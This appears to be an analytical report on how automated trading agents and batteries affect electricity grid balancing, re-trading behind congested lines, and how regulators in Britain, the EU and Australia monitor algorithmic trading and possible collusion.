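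A battery owner can earn the imbalance price without making a trade. Belgium's system operator publishes a provisional imbalance price every minute during delivery. When that price is high, an agent can discharge the battery and be paid the imbalance price for the surplus. Flexible demand can react in the same way, for example when software pauses electric car charging.

These strategies depend on how a country calculates the imbalance price. *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders* (Cary and Morstyn, 2026) explains that Britain used one price for shortages and another for surpluses until November 2015. A gas plant with costs of £90 per MWh that produced 30 MWh more than it had sold might have received only £60 per MWh and lost £900, even when the grid was short. Britain now uses one price for both. If that price is £140, the same plant earns £1,500, and NESO avoids buying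 30 MWh at that price or more. Belgium's system operator encourages this kind of response. Germany prohibits deliberate imbalances, and its regulator issued fines in 2021 for sales of electricity that wasn't available.

Traders' reaction to an imbalance, normally helpful, becomes harmful if the system operator, NESO, has already dealt with it. Large British plants and batteries submit their final schedules an hour before delivery, but trading continues until 15 minutes before. If NESO sees at 17:10 that the grid will be 100 MWh short at 18:00 and orders a gas plant to cover the shortage, traders who see the same shortage can still buy another 100 MWh until 17:45. The grid then has 100 MWh too much, and NESO has to reverse its order. NESO lists this overlap between trading and balancing among the problems in its 2026 call for input on reform.

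The response to a price can also come from the wrong part of the grid. Britain has one national price, so a shortage in London gives the operator of a battery in Scotland a reason to discharge it even when the lines to the south are full. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, NESO is also concerned that operators of small units can position them to profit from congestion, because they don't have to submit or follow a final schedule.

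### A simple feedback model

Suppose the grid is 100 MW short, and the shortage would last if nobody reacted. At the end of each period, agents see the current imbalance and together change their output by *k* times that amount in the opposite direction. They keep the change in place, so

next imbalance = (1 − k) × last imbalance

Here *k* is the combined response of all the agents. A negative imbalance is a surplus.

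| Combined response | Start | After 1 period | After 2 periods | After 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 100 MW | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| k = 1 | 100 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 1.5 | 100 MW | −50 | 25 | −12.5 |
| k = 2 | 100 MW | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| k = 3 | 100 MW | −200 | 400 | −800 |

Up to *k* = 1, the agents reduce the shortage without overshooting. Between 1 and 2 they overshoot, but each swing is smaller than the one before. Above 2 the swings grow.

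No single agent determines *k*, the combined response. An agent that corrects the whole imbalance has a response of 1, which is ideal if no other agent responds. Three such agents, each unaware of the others, have a combined response of 3. A firm would not detect this problem by testing its agent in a simulator that leaves out the other two.

Delay makes the problem worse. If agents see each imbalance one period late, the formula becomes

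next imbalance = last imbalance − k × the imbalance before it

With a response of *k* = 1.5 and a delay of one period, the imbalance goes from 100 MW to 100, −50, −200, −125, 175 and 362.5 MW. Without the delay, the same response would have made the imbalance die out. The swings die out only if *k* is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one period, and below about 0.62 with a delay of two.

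Errors add up when trading agents use the same forecast. If 25 agents use different forecasts and each is typically wrong by 10 MW, some errors cancel out and the total error is typically about 50 MW. If all 25 use the same forecast, the total is typically 250 MW.

Shared software can also make batteries react at the same time. If 1,000 MW of batteries all discharge once the price reaches €200 per MWh, all of that power arrives when the price rises from €199 to €200. If their owners had chosen thresholds spread evenly between €100 and €300, a rise of €20 would bring only 100 MW. It is realistic for many batteries to share software, since two products run about two-thirds of the Australian battery capacity that Eschenbaum could link to a software provider.

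Real fleets also have limits that the formula leaves out. Suppose *k* is 3 but the batteries can deliver or absorb only 150 MW. When the grid is 100 MW short, they discharge at their full 150 MW and create a surplus of 50 MW. They then cut their output by 3 × 50 = 150 MW, and the grid is 100 MW short again. The imbalance alternates between these two values indefinitely instead of growing.

A battery's storage capacity does little to limit fast swings in its output. A 100 MW battery that switches between charging and discharging every minute moves only 1.7 MWh each way, so it can continue for hours. The owner pays for energy losses and wear, which discourages small swings but doesn't prevent profitable ones. A gas turbine needs minutes to change its output substantially, whereas a battery can go from full charging to full discharging in about a second unless its software prevents it.

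### Reactions to the imbalance price

The clearest evidence of overshooting comes from a simulation in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026). The simulation uses Belgium's recorded imbalances and balancing offers for 2023 and adds batteries that react to the published price. Each battery discharges at full power if the price is above an upper threshold, charges at full power if it is below a lower one, and otherwise does nothing. The price reaches the batteries after a delay, for example two minutes. After every reaction, the simulator recalculates the imbalance, the reserves the system operator needs and the next price.

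With 200 MW of batteries reacting, the system operator's balancing costs were about 12.5% lower than with none. Beyond 200 MW the savings shrank, and from 450 MW costs were higher than if no batteries had reacted. The batteries' profit per megawatt fell as more of them joined, but they still made money at 450 MW and above, so their owners would have no financial reason to stop when their reactions began to harm the grid.

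This is partly because Belgium settles imbalances over quarter-hours. A grid that is 100 MW short for half of a quarter-hour and 100 MW over for the other half counts as balanced. In the simulation, minute-by-minute imbalances changed markedly as the fleet grew, while the quarter-hour averages hardly moved. The system operator has to pay for reserves to counter the swings, but the settlement doesn't fully charge the batteries for causing them.

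Bruninx and colleagues assumed that no battery takes account of its own effect on the price or of the other batteries. Agents that did so might trade less aggressively. Even in this simulation, cautious batteries, which react only to more extreme prices, earned more than the medium-risk group once the fleet reached 100 MW. The model also leaves out the exchange of reserves with neighbouring countries, which Belgium has since joined. The 450 MW figure is therefore a rough guide to when problems might start, and the study does not show that they have started.

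It is hard to tell from public data whether automated trading has disturbed the balancing of the grid. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) describes reactions to imbalance prices as virtually impossible to measure with public data, so it models them as batteries run by learning agents. Each agent trains on historical data to maximise its own battery's profit. Because the agent's trades did not affect the prices in that data, its training gives it no basis for predicting an overshoot.

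Evidence from real trading is more favourable. Cary and Morstyn studied British traders that own no plant and deliberately end up with an imbalance. From 2021 to 2024, these traders' combined position averaged between 123 and 198 MWh per half-hour, depending on the method of calculation, compared with an average imbalance of 233 MWh for the whole system. Cary and Morstyn removed the positions from the records and recalculated how much balancing NESO would have needed. By their estimate, the traders reduced the total volume by 3.1–3.9 TWh, or 16–20%, and saved £347–396 million in balancing costs over the four years.

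This can be consistent with a 2019 finding by Elexon, Britain's settlement administrator, that these traders usually had a surplus when the whole system did. Suppose the system would have been 150 MWh short without these traders, and they buy 200 MWh. They then have a surplus of 200 MWh and the system has a surplus of 50 MWh. Although they appear to have added to a surplus, they reduced the imbalance by two-thirds.

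Traders overshot in this way in 14–25% of half-hours. In 35–43% of half-hours, the imbalance was no smaller with them than without them. In the feedback model, this means the combined response was sometimes above 1 and occasionally above 2, but on average it was moderate enough to help balance the grid. The most extreme imbalances also became smaller.

Cary and Morstyn assume that everyone else would have behaved the same way without these traders, and they ignore congestion. The company Outlook Energy funded the studentship behind the research. The data identify traders by their registration, not by whether software placed the orders, so they cannot show what automation contributed. They also cover whole half-hours, which would hide swings like those in the Belgian simulation, so both results could be true of the same market.

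German experience shows how much the effect of trading on grid balancing depends on the imbalance price. Cary and Morstyn cite a study by Just and Weber of 2009 to 2011, when German imbalance prices were fairly predictable but had little connection with market prices. Some firms exploited the difference, which worsened imbalances and raised costs for consumers. Koch and Maskos later found that German traders reacted to published figures on the system's balance, and that these reactions reduced the need for balancing. As Cary and Morstyn report them, neither finding depends on the trading being automated.

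### Sudden steps between trading periods

Consumption changes smoothly, but electricity is traded in fixed periods. Suppose consumption rises steadily from 1,000 to 1,400 MW over an hour. A plant that delivers the hourly average produces 1,200 MW throughout, which is 200 MW too much at the start and 200 MW too little at the end. With quarter-hour products, it would deliver 1,050, 1,150, 1,250 and 1,350 MW, and the gap would never exceed 50 MW. Europe's move to quarter-hour prices in 2025 should therefore make these gaps smaller.

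The hourly steps in scheduled output are large enough to affect the grid frequency across continental Europe. On 10 January 2019, just after 21:00, the frequency fell to about 49.81 cycles a second. Plants had reduced their output on the hour, as their schedules required, while consumption was falling more gradually. A faulty measurement on lines between Germany and Austria had already lowered the frequency slightly. France cut off about 1,500 MW of industrial consumption under contracts for such emergencies. After investigating, the system operators attributed the drop to the schedules and the faulty measurement, not to trading software.

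Batteries could make the steps sharper. A coal plant moves from one schedule to the next over several minutes, which smooths the change, but a battery can do it almost instantly. If ten batteries of 100 MW each charged until 18:00 and then discharged, they would add 2,000 MW within seconds. Even a simple trading strategy could cause this if the price were low in one quarter-hour and high in the next.

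### Batteries that sell the same energy repeatedly

Britain's best-documented conflict between trading and balancing is about congestion. Batteries behind congested lines may resell energy after NESO has stopped them from delivering it. Ofgem gives the example of a 50 MW battery that holds 100 MWh.

The battery sells energy for the half-hour from 06:00, but the wind is strong and the lines out of the area are full. NESO stops the delivery, and the battery's software sells the same 25 MWh again for 08:00. NESO also stops the 06:30 delivery, and the software resells that energy for 08:30. When NESO stops the 07:00 delivery, the software instead cancels a purchase planned for 14:30, because the battery no longer needs to recharge as much. The lines are still full at 08:00, so NESO has to stop the battery again. This continues until the congestion ends, and the battery may remain almost full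 all day.

Suppose the battery sells 25 MWh at £80 per MWh, then pays NESO £70 per MWh to be released from delivering it. The battery keeps £250 and still has the energy. NESO receives £1,750 but pays a gas plant in England £110 per MWh, or £2,750, to replace the energy, a net cost of £1,000. If the battery sells the same 25 MWh four times and is released each time, it earns £1,000 and NESO's net cost is £4,000.

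Pumped-storage plants still account for most of the £99 million in costs that NESO attributes to re-trading in 2025/26, but the monthly cost from batteries grew from £0.09 million in April 2024 to £3.9 million in March 2026. Re-trading costs are still small compared with the cost of congestion from overloaded lines, which was £1.7 billion in 2024/25, more than 25 times the cost of re-trading that year.

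These estimates depend on how NESO identifies re-trading. NESO counts half-hours in which it stopped a unit that had raised its planned output after an earlier stop. The £99 million estimate uses a 12-hour search window. *Storage Behind Constraints* (2026), also by NESO, gives a range of £58.2 million to £97.9 million for the calendar year 2025, probably because NESO also tried shorter windows. The method includes some units that raised their output for unrelated reasons, and misses energy that units resold more than 12 hours after a stop.

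Automation makes re-trading easier to repeat but does not seem to cause it. Ofgem reports that battery operators generally rely on algorithms for pricing and dispatch, though traders' involvement varies. But it also describes re-trading as an old issue, and the pumped-storage plants that account for most of the cost plan over days or even weeks. A human trader could follow the same strategy by phone. NESO calls it "a rational response, not malicious behaviour". *UK: NESO looks to tackle BESS repetitive re-trading* (Critchley, 2026) reports a more critical view from the trade union Prospect, which argues that investors are profiting at other consumers' expense.

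### NESO's proposal and the industry's answer

NESO presented its plans in August 2026, after considering 16 options with the industry. Its preferred quick remedy, option 3A, changes the order in which the control room acts when a line is full. NESO would first reduce generation or increase demand, then stop batteries and pumped-storage plants from discharging, and only then instruct them to charge. It expects this change to take three to six months to introduce.

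NESO would then often stop a wind farm before a battery, even if stopping the battery is cheaper at that moment. Suppose a wind farm charges £60 per MWh to stop, because it would lose a subsidy, and replacement energy costs £110. Stopping the wind farm then costs £170 per MWh, compared with £40 for the battery in the earlier example. But if the wind farm is stopped instead, the battery discharges and has no energy left to resell. Four stops of the battery would cost £160 per MWh and five would cost £200, so stopping the wind farm is cheaper only if the congestion would have led to at least five stops. This ignores the energy that would remain in the battery if it were stopped, which is worth something once the lines are free.

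A variant, 3AA, would keep batteries in the normal price order when NESO wants them to charge. They could then absorb wind power that would otherwise be wasted, but some of that energy could start another round of reselling. NESO is also considering changes that would take one or two years, including a limit of one discharge cycle per period of congestion and a market in which batteries sell their availability in advance.

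The Electricity Storage Network, which represents storage firms, responded on 2 September. According to Regen's *ESN response to NESO feedback request on repetitive retrading options* (2026), it rejected option 3A because NESO had not shown that it would save money, and because stopping more wind farms could raise costs and emissions. Its members preferred 3AA, but not strongly enough to recommend it. They most favoured the market for availability. They also wanted NESO to buy reserve services where the lines can carry them, which would remove one reason batteries behind full lines have to discharge.

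The firms' objection to NESO's figures has some merit, although they have money at stake. When a Scottish battery resells energy, it takes a sale from another plant and lowers the wholesale price. NESO's estimate leaves out this effect on prices. Modo Energy's *Constraints retrading* (2026) estimates that replacement energy cost £180 million between December 2024 and April 2026, of which pumped-storage plants caused £140 million. After accounting for lower wholesale prices, the money batteries returned to NESO and the surplus wind power they stored, it finds that Scottish batteries saved consumers about £30 million. It estimates that a ban would reduce this saving to about £11 million.

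Modo Energy sells data and forecasts to the battery industry, and its estimate depends on what wholesale prices would have been without the batteries, which nobody can observe. It also treats option 3A as a ban, whereas NESO could still use storage once other options had run out. But Modo is right that a payment by NESO is not the same as a cost to consumers. NESO should work out the cost to consumers before it changes the order in which it uses these options, since its published timetable applies the formal cost-benefit analysis only to the longer-term options.

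### What each remedy would cost

A ramp limit is the simplest protection against synchronised swings. If a fleet that faces a shortage of 100 MW may change its output by only 20 MW a minute, the shortage falls to 80, 60, 40, 20 and then zero. With a two-minute delay, the fleet would still overshoot, but by about 40 MW instead of its full capacity. The slower response leaves the system operator to supply 3.3 MWh more than an immediate and perfect correction would. That matters little on an ordinary evening, but it matters a lot when a large power station fails and the grid needs every battery at once. The limit should therefore exempt batteries that respond to a fall in frequency. Bruninx and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which batteries would have to follow a prescribed shape when they react, or pay a penalty for contributing to large overshoots.

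Firm final schedules would give the system operator, NESO, reliable information before it acts. The British government has proposed closing the market an hour before delivery, when large units submit their schedules. But a wind farm operator that learns during that hour that it will be 20 MWh short could then no longer buy the energy, and NESO would have to find it among the plants available at short notice. Cary and Morstyn point out that the traders they studied tend to open their positions in that last hour. They estimate savings of £87–99 million a year, about as much as NESO attributes to re-trading. Some of these savings would remain, because some traders would act earlier with poorer forecasts.

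NESO's summary of responses to its call for input reports the same objection from market participants, many of whom doubted that firms could still balance their own positions under an earlier deadline. Energy UK's *response to NESO Call for Input on Balancing Settlement and Dispatch* (2026) suggests the opposite change, letting plants submit their final schedules closer to delivery. This would also remove the overlap, but give NESO less time to act.

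A better imbalance price formula keeps more of the useful flexibility, but which formula works best depends on how many batteries react to the price. Belgium's current formula ignores imbalances below 25 MW, so the price can jump when the imbalance exceeds that limit. It also lets a small purchase of very expensive reserves set the price for a whole quarter-hour. Bruninx and colleagues tested a formula that averages the cost of reserves by volume. It led to the lowest balancing costs once the simulated fleet reached 300 MW, because it triggered fewer overshoots. With smaller fleets, the current formula did better because its extreme prices attracted more help.

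Shorter settlement periods would make participants pay for swings that now cancel out within a single period. If Belgium settled every minute, a battery that discharged during a surplus would lose money on that minute. This would preserve flexibility but make metering and accounting more expensive. NESO's respondents gave little support even to five-minute periods because of the cost and complexity.

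The imbalance price could also reflect congestion, as *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) proposes. A battery behind a full line might then receive £10 per MWh for discharging, while one near London receives £140. The owner of the first battery would have a reason to wait or charge instead. The difficulty is political as much as technical, because two owners with identical batteries would earn very different amounts.

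Delaying the price signal is a poor remedy. If agents still react to it, the delay makes swings more likely, as the feedback model shows. If they stop reacting, the grid loses their help, and firms with good private forecasts gain an advantage. In Bunn and Kermer's simulation of the Austrian market, cited by Cary and Morstyn, speculators helped balance the system as long as the relevant information was published promptly.

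Random reaction times work better, at least in theory. If a random fifth of the agents may react each minute, a combined response of 3 becomes 0.6, and an imbalance of 100 MW shrinks to 40, 16 and then 6.4 MW over three minutes. However, the rule slows correction when few agents are available. A response of 1, which would have corrected the whole imbalance in a minute, becomes 0.2 and leaves 51 MW after three minutes. The rule would also need enforcement, because an agent that reacts before its turn gets the best price.

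Central dispatch would be the most far-reaching remedy, because the system operator would schedule plants and batteries together within the limits of every line. It would therefore not schedule a battery to discharge onto a line that is already full. NESO agrees that efficient scheduling from the start would do most to end repetitive re-trading, but expects the reform to take several years. Some feedback would remain, since agents in Australia, which already has central dispatch, can still change their offers between five-minute calculations.

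Under central dispatch, owners lose much of their freedom to use what they know. A battery's operator may know that a cell is overheating, or that a customer next door will need power in ten minutes, but a central program can use such facts only if its bidding format lets operators include them. Storage firms want to keep the ability to trade close to delivery, according to Regen's *Electricity Storage Network response to balancing, settlement and dispatch reform* (2026). Energy UK argues that letting owners schedule their own plants remains the best way to share risk between them and NESO. It would prefer NESO to make more use of trades agreed in advance, in which the owner of a battery behind a congested line commits to a schedule for a fixed payment. The owner would then give up flexibility only for the hours NESO has paid for.

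## What can regulators see, and whom do they hold responsible?

Rules on trading agents work only if someone detects violations. In the EU, exchanges and other intermediaries monitor the trading they arrange, ACER monitors the whole market, and national regulators investigate.

### From an alert to a fine

Suppose a battery's agent cancels several large buy orders within a second of selling its energy, and the exchange's surveillance software raises an alert. An analyst looks for earlier examples and may ask the firm for an explanation. A single case is weak evidence, but if similar cancellations followed thirty sales in a month, the exchange has good reason to suspect layering.

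It must then send a suspicious transaction and order report to ACER and the national regulator no later than four weeks after becoming aware of the event. ACER's *Market surveillance by persons professionally arranging or executing transactions* (2026) explains that the deadline also applies to brokers and other intermediaries. ACER expects a person to screen each alert before the intermediary reports it.

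ACER also searches for suspicious trading itself. It collects more than 80 million records a day from across the EU, so it can connect buy orders on one exchange with a sale on another. In 2025 ACER screened over 14,000 alerts and shared more than 1,300 cases with national regulators. It sent only 25 formal notifications of suspicious behaviour in the year to March 2026.

The national regulator first reviews a case to decide whether to investigate. If it investigates, it gathers evidence such as the agent's order history and the firm's emails. If it finds a breach, it passes the results to the authority that decides on penalties under national law, which may be its own board, a prosecutor or a separate sanctioning body. The regulator can also close the case or send a warning letter.

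ACER's *National regulatory authorities’ activities related to suspicious transactions and order reports* (2026) shows how far cases based on intermediaries' reports had got by the end of January 2026:

| Stage | Cases opened in 2023 | Cases opened in 2024 | Cases opened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial review** | 48% | 49% | 78% |
| **Investigation** | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| **Enforcement** | None | 5% | 2% |
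| **Closed** | 48% | 37% | 10% |

Almost half the cases from 2023 were still in initial review more than two years later, although some regulators may have been slow to tell ACER about progress. Regulators closed 30 cases from 2023 and 2024 in the year after ACER's previous report. They found no breach in 21, sent warning letters in three and merged two with other cases. They found a breach in the remaining four, but only two of these ended in a final decision confirming it.

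National authorities issued eight decisions on breaches of REMIT in 2025, with fines of €13.06 million. Two French decisions about gas capacity auctions account for €12 million of that, and both are under appeal. ACER does not mention a trading agent in describing any of the eight. In one electricity case, Energi Danmark paid about €51,000 for taking up cross-border capacity by trading with itself. In another, the Finnish regulator took until December 2025 to rule on Kinect's mistaken offer of November 2023, which the whole market had noticed within a day.

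Total fines are a poor measure of how well enforcement works because a few large cases dominate them. Excluding the French decisions, fines in the year to March 2026 came to little more than €1.2 million. In August 2026, a single Italian fine for breaching the manipulation article was €5 million, according to the energy-trading blogger Aviv (2026).

The 2024 revision gave ACER the power to investigate cross-border cases itself, and ACER announced in its *REMIT Quarterly Q4 2025* that it would start doing so in the second half of 2026. National authorities still impose the penalties. Financial regulators share oversight of electricity futures and other financial instruments under a separate EU law on market abuse.

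### What surveillance misses

Intermediaries sent 204 suspicion reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Part of the rise came from one intermediary that was still adjusting a new alert system. Between December 2024 and March 2025, that intermediary sent 35 reports about late disclosure of inside information, which ACER combined into six cases. Reports about manipulation alone rose from 84 to 149, which is better evidence of closer surveillance.

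In November 2025 ACER surveyed intermediaries that together arrange almost 91% of the volume traded on the EU's organised marketplaces. On average, it scored them at 69% for capability, which covers staff, procedures and software, but below 25% for effectiveness. Of the respondents, 65 said they had procedures for reporting suspicions, but only 30 had sent a relevant report about trading between July 2024 and June 2025.

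The effectiveness score is a rough measure. ACER based 65% of it on the number and quality of suspicion reports and the rest on how actively intermediaries question and check their clients, so a small broker with honest clients would score badly. But the survey also found weaknesses that don't depend on this formula. Many intermediaries rely on basic tools, and only a minority use professional surveillance software. At over a third of intermediaries, surveillance staff can be removed from their duties without their consent, which could discourage an analyst from reporting a large client.

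ACER has no indication that significant breaches are going unnoticed. That is only mildly reassuring, because a survey of intermediaries cannot reveal breaches that none of them detected. An order can also be wrong without looking suspicious, as happened with the Kwinana battery's offers.

Nine of the 24 national regulators that answered ACER's questions reported a lack of resources, including too few staff, high turnover and no dedicated software. Some also have little time to act before national limitation periods expire. ACER had 453 possible breaches under review at the end of March 2026. In August, ACER (2026) gave the same number for the end of June, so the backlog had apparently not shrunk.

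More automation could help regulators sort alerts. At ACER's June 2026 workshop, 73% of the 70 voters agreed that algorithmic trading requires more automated surveillance, including the use of AI. But the backlog will grow if software produces alerts faster than people can investigate them.

### Declarations, records and identifiers

Under REMIT's Article 5a, a firm that trades algorithmically must notify ACER and the regulator of the country where it is registered. Most firms do this through the EU's register of market participants. The regulator may ask the firm to describe its strategies, their trading parameters and its controls. The firm must keep records of these for five years.

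In the layering example, a regulator could ask why the agent cancelled its buy orders. If the agent follows fixed rules, the firm can point to the rule that triggered the cancellations, but if it learned its strategy, a description such as "maximises profit within its position limits" explains almost nothing. The regulator would also need the reward formula, the training data and the exact version of the agent that placed the orders. An agent that retrains every night produces about 1,826 versions in five years. ACER does not mention model versions in its overview of the duty, so a careful firm should decide how to preserve them before a regulator asks for them.

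By early 2026, only 671 of the 21,169 registered participants (about 3%) had declared algorithmic trading. ACER contrasts this low number with the widespread automation its analysts observe. But most registered participants are not active on an exchange. In the first quarter of 2026, 2,812 participants traded electricity or gas on organised marketplaces, and 1,655 traded intraday electricity. If all 671 declared firms traded in these markets, they would make up 24% of the first group and 41% of the second.

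These percentages don't show how many firms failed to declare. A large share of volume can also come from a small number of firms. If 100 firms trade 10 GWh each and 900 trade 0.5 GWh each, the first 100 account for 69% of the volume but only 10% of the firms. Trading on EPEX could therefore be highly automated even if the list of algorithmic traders is fairly short.

Under-reporting is still likely. The definition includes even simple programs bought from a vendor, and a small firm may not realise that its subscription counts. ACER also refers to dozens of traders in the Netherlands that registered as market participants only after the regulator, ACM, intervened. To measure under-reporting, regulators would have to sample active firms, inspect how they place orders and compare the results with the register.

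From 29 October 2027, reports to ACER on standard electricity and gas contracts must include the identification code of any algorithm that placed the order or concluded the trade. This will make it easy to find firms that report an algorithm's code but have not declared algorithmic trading, though it will not reveal firms that omit both.

The code should also make investigations faster. If one firm's agents post 500 orders in an hour and 40 of those orders look suspicious, an analyst could check whether the 40 came from one agent or from several working together. But if each firm invents its own code, a vendor's product used by 200 clients could appear as 200 unrelated algorithms. A common product code would reveal shared software of the kind that Eschenbaum studied in Australia.

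AEMC's staff suggest a simpler label for Australia, which would state on each bid whether the participant used AI or an automatic rebidding program. Australian participants must already keep records of the information behind a bid and of who authorised the strategy. But AEMC's staff understand that the bid files from one widely used program, while technically compliant, are relatively simple and contain limited information. The regulator could use the label to choose which bids to examine, but not to learn why they were made.

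### One strategy, four companies

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies contribute to the same orders. For example, one company might own a battery, while a vendor supplies the agent, a trading firm runs it, and an exchange member provides market access.

The last arrangement is direct electronic access, in which the client sends orders to the marketplace through the provider's trading account. The orders may pass through the provider's trading system. In sponsored access, they bypass the provider's infrastructure. The provider's software then cannot easily block an order, so the provider needs controls at the exchange or in the client's connection.

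| | What it can see | Main duties under REMIT |
|---|---|---|
| **Battery owner** | The battery's output and earnings | None under Article 5a if another firm does all the trading |
| **Software vendor** | The algorithm, and possibly its behaviour for many clients | None under Article 5a if it does not trade or provide access |
| **Trading firm** | Its own orders, positions and settings | Declare algorithmic trading, test and control the agent, keep records |
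| **Access provider** | Orders sent through its account | Declare the access, have risk controls, report suspicious orders |

Article 5a gives the vendor the fewest duties, even though the vendor may be best placed to notice a problem that affects many firms. If a software update makes the agent post and cancel misleading orders, the trading firm is still responsible for them. The firm can demand compensation from the vendor if their contract allows it, but it cannot transfer its legal duties to the vendor. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates, preserve old versions and help with an investigation.

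The access provider is not automatically guilty of its client's manipulation. It did what REMIT requires if it had reasonable controls and reported the pattern promptly. If it noticed the pattern but stayed silent to keep the client's fees, it broke its own duty to report, even if the regulator cannot prove manipulation. In 2025 a national regulator told ACER that an intermediary might have failed to report a breach, the first such case in three years.

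The owner's position depends on its role. An owner that only receives a share of the earnings has little control over individual orders. An owner that sends orders itself through the provider's account must register as a market participant and declare any algorithmic trading. An owner that learns of the misleading orders and asks the trading firm to continue may share responsibility for the manipulation, because REMIT's prohibition is not limited to the company named on the order.

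A vendor could be liable for the same reason if it designed the strategy to mislead other traders. CNMC's fine on the Spanish consultancy Neuro does not settle whether a vendor that only supplies software is liable, because Neuro also placed the orders.

A client with direct electronic access may also offer it to clients of its own. The exchange might then receive an order through a member that has never dealt with the company behind the strategy. ACER's register is meant to show these arrangements, but it contains mistakes. When ACER contacted 157 registered access providers for its survey, 17 replied, and seven of those did not provide access. The 17 may not be typical, but an investigator who relies on the register could lose time on the wrong company.

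### Looking for collusion

The surveillance described so far searches for suspicious orders from one firm or a few connected firms. Tacit collusion is harder to find, because each firm's orders may be lawful and look normal.

One option is a price screen, a program that searches public prices and bids for patterns that competition does not easily explain. It might flag intervals in which several sellers moved capacity to higher prices although demand and fuel costs had not changed. False alarms are a serious problem because the market runs every five minutes, which gives each Australian region 105,120 intervals a year. If a screen wrongly flags 1% of them and an analyst needs two hours to check each one, the false alarms from a single region take about 2,100 hours a year, more than one person's working year. A stricter threshold reduces the work but misses smaller effects.

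Regulators who inspect an agent's code can find an explicit instruction to match a rival's price. But a learning agent's code may specify only how to maximise profit, while its strategy lies in millions of numbers that the agent adjusted during training. AEMC cites a 2021 paper by Matteo Courthoud showing that an algorithm's inputs may also fail to reveal whether it can learn to collude. In the simulation by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, for example, agents learned to retaliate without seeing one another's bids.

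A regulator could also have an agent retrained from scratch, or with no weight on future profit, and see whether prices fall. Doing this in the live market would interfere with the firm's business, and Courthoud, as quoted by AEMC, concludes that "one cannot ask firms to reset their algorithms". Retraining a copy in a simulator avoids the disruption, but collusion that depends on particular rivals may disappear against simulated ones, so the test could clear an agent that colludes in the real market. A fall in prices would not prove collusion either, because the retrained agent may have learned a better strategy.

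A less intrusive method uses the experiments that learning agents already run. Suppose an agent that normally offers power at AU$90 per MWh tries AU$60 for a few intervals. If its rivals cut their offers soon afterwards and later return to AU$90, they may have been punishing it for undercutting them. An investigator would need many such episodes to rule out changes in wind, demand or available capacity. The method also fails once agents stop experimenting.

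None of these methods is reliable alone, but a regulator can combine them. A quick screen can select a few suspicious groups of sellers, and a recalculation of the market like Eschenbaum's can test their bids. It makes sense to demand code, training records or a simulation only after those two steps. This order limits the work and puts the heaviest demands on the firms whose bids still look suspicious.

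### The staff's three-way difficulty

AEMC staff describe a "trilemma" for policymakers. They can wait until collusion occurs, but consumers would pay for it in the meantime. They can try to detect it, which may be impossible or too expensive. Or they can restrict AI and pricing algorithms altogether and lose the benefits, such as cheaper bidding for small batteries.

Regulators also have options between these extremes. Eschenbaum's study, which appeared after the staff wrote their paper, found signs of softer competition using mostly public data, without access to anyone's code. Regulators can therefore afford some detection, even if continuously monitoring every agent would cost too much. They can also restrict particular practices without banning automation, for example by barring a vendor from using one client's private data to set another client's bids.

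A regulator that finds collusion may not be able to punish it. The lawyer J. Chan argued in 2021 that Australian competition law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the electricity market. The law bans cartels, concerted practices and misuse of market power, but no court has decided whether any of these bans covers agents that learn to keep prices high without an agreement. European competition law has a similar gap, because it allows firms to adapt independently to what they expect their rivals to do.

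Chan proposed extending the ban on concerted practices to firms that were aware their conduct harmed competition and took no reasonable steps to prevent it. An owner who did not know its agent was colluding would have a defence, but would lose it by ignoring clear evidence. The proposal still depends on economic analysis that can distinguish collusion from market power. Firms might also avoid looking for evidence that would make them liable, though a duty to test agents above a certain size would reduce their incentive to do so.

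Chan also wanted generators to notify the competition authority when they changed their algorithms. AEMC's staff point out that neither firms nor regulators may know which changes matter. If every change counted, a generator whose agent retrains every night would file 365 notices a year. If only changes to the source code counted, it might file none even if the agent's strategy changed completely. A better trigger would be a change in the reward, the inputs or the limits, or a large change in how the agent behaves in a standard test.

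The AEMC's staff recommended a working group with the competition authority and the AER. They also mentioned codes of conduct and formal statements by boards and chief executives. A signed statement would make it harder for senior managers to claim they knew nothing about the agent, but it would not make the agent's decisions easier to explain.

### Britain's approach and the EU AI Act

Great Britain kept its own version of REMIT after leaving the EU, so Article 5a does not apply there. Ofgem, the energy regulator, considers existing rules adequate for AI. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), published in May, sets out good practice rather than new legal duties. It covers market participants, technology companies and network operators, and is organised around four outcomes: safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability.

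Ofgem holds organisations accountable for the consequences of their use of AI. A firm that followed Ofgem's advice for a battery's trading agent would name the people responsible, assess how the agent might fail, and keep records that explain its decisions in reasonable detail. Ofgem recommends human oversight from the earliest stage but warns that people may trust an AI system too much. It also advises firms to assess the whole system around the AI, because nobody can test an AI system fully. A separate order limit may improve safety more than another month of testing the agent.

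Ofgem prefers this approach because detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality in a technology that changes quickly. That is a good argument against prescribing how an agent should trade, but a weak one against asking firms to declare that they use one, since they can do so however the technology changes. The guidance alone gives Ofgem no equivalent of the EU's list of 671 firms.

Yu's independent review of September 2026 starts from a more ambitious view of what AI could do for the electricity system. It makes recommendations in four areas: clear governance for increasing autonomy, risk-based planning and operation using AI, consumer benefits from flexibility, and faster use of proven systems. In the interim plan, Yu described autonomy as letting software carry out certain grid functions within defined parameters and safety frameworks, and warned that unclear rules on testing and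 accountability can make companies avoid even mature technology.

Yu therefore argues that governance has to develop before the grid can rely on more autonomous software, whereas Ofgem mostly fits AI into its existing rules. The two approaches are compatible, since Ofgem's guidance supports clear accountability and proportionate assurance, and Ofgem planned a call for input on AI assurance for summer 2026. Yu's review covers electricity networks, where operators control their own equipment. Its ideas would need adapting to govern trading agents, which also affect competitors who never agreed to the agents' safety framework. The government intends to respond to the review by the end of 2026 as part of a strategy for AI in clean energy.

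The EU's AI Act adds few rules for trading agents. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity. These systems directly protect infrastructure, people or property, such as a program that disconnects an overheating battery. An agent that only decides when to sell the battery's energy is not normally a safety component, and the list has no separate entry for energy trading. A program that does both jobs could fall under the high-risk rules because of its safety function. Agents that follow only rules written by people fall outside the act's definition of AI.

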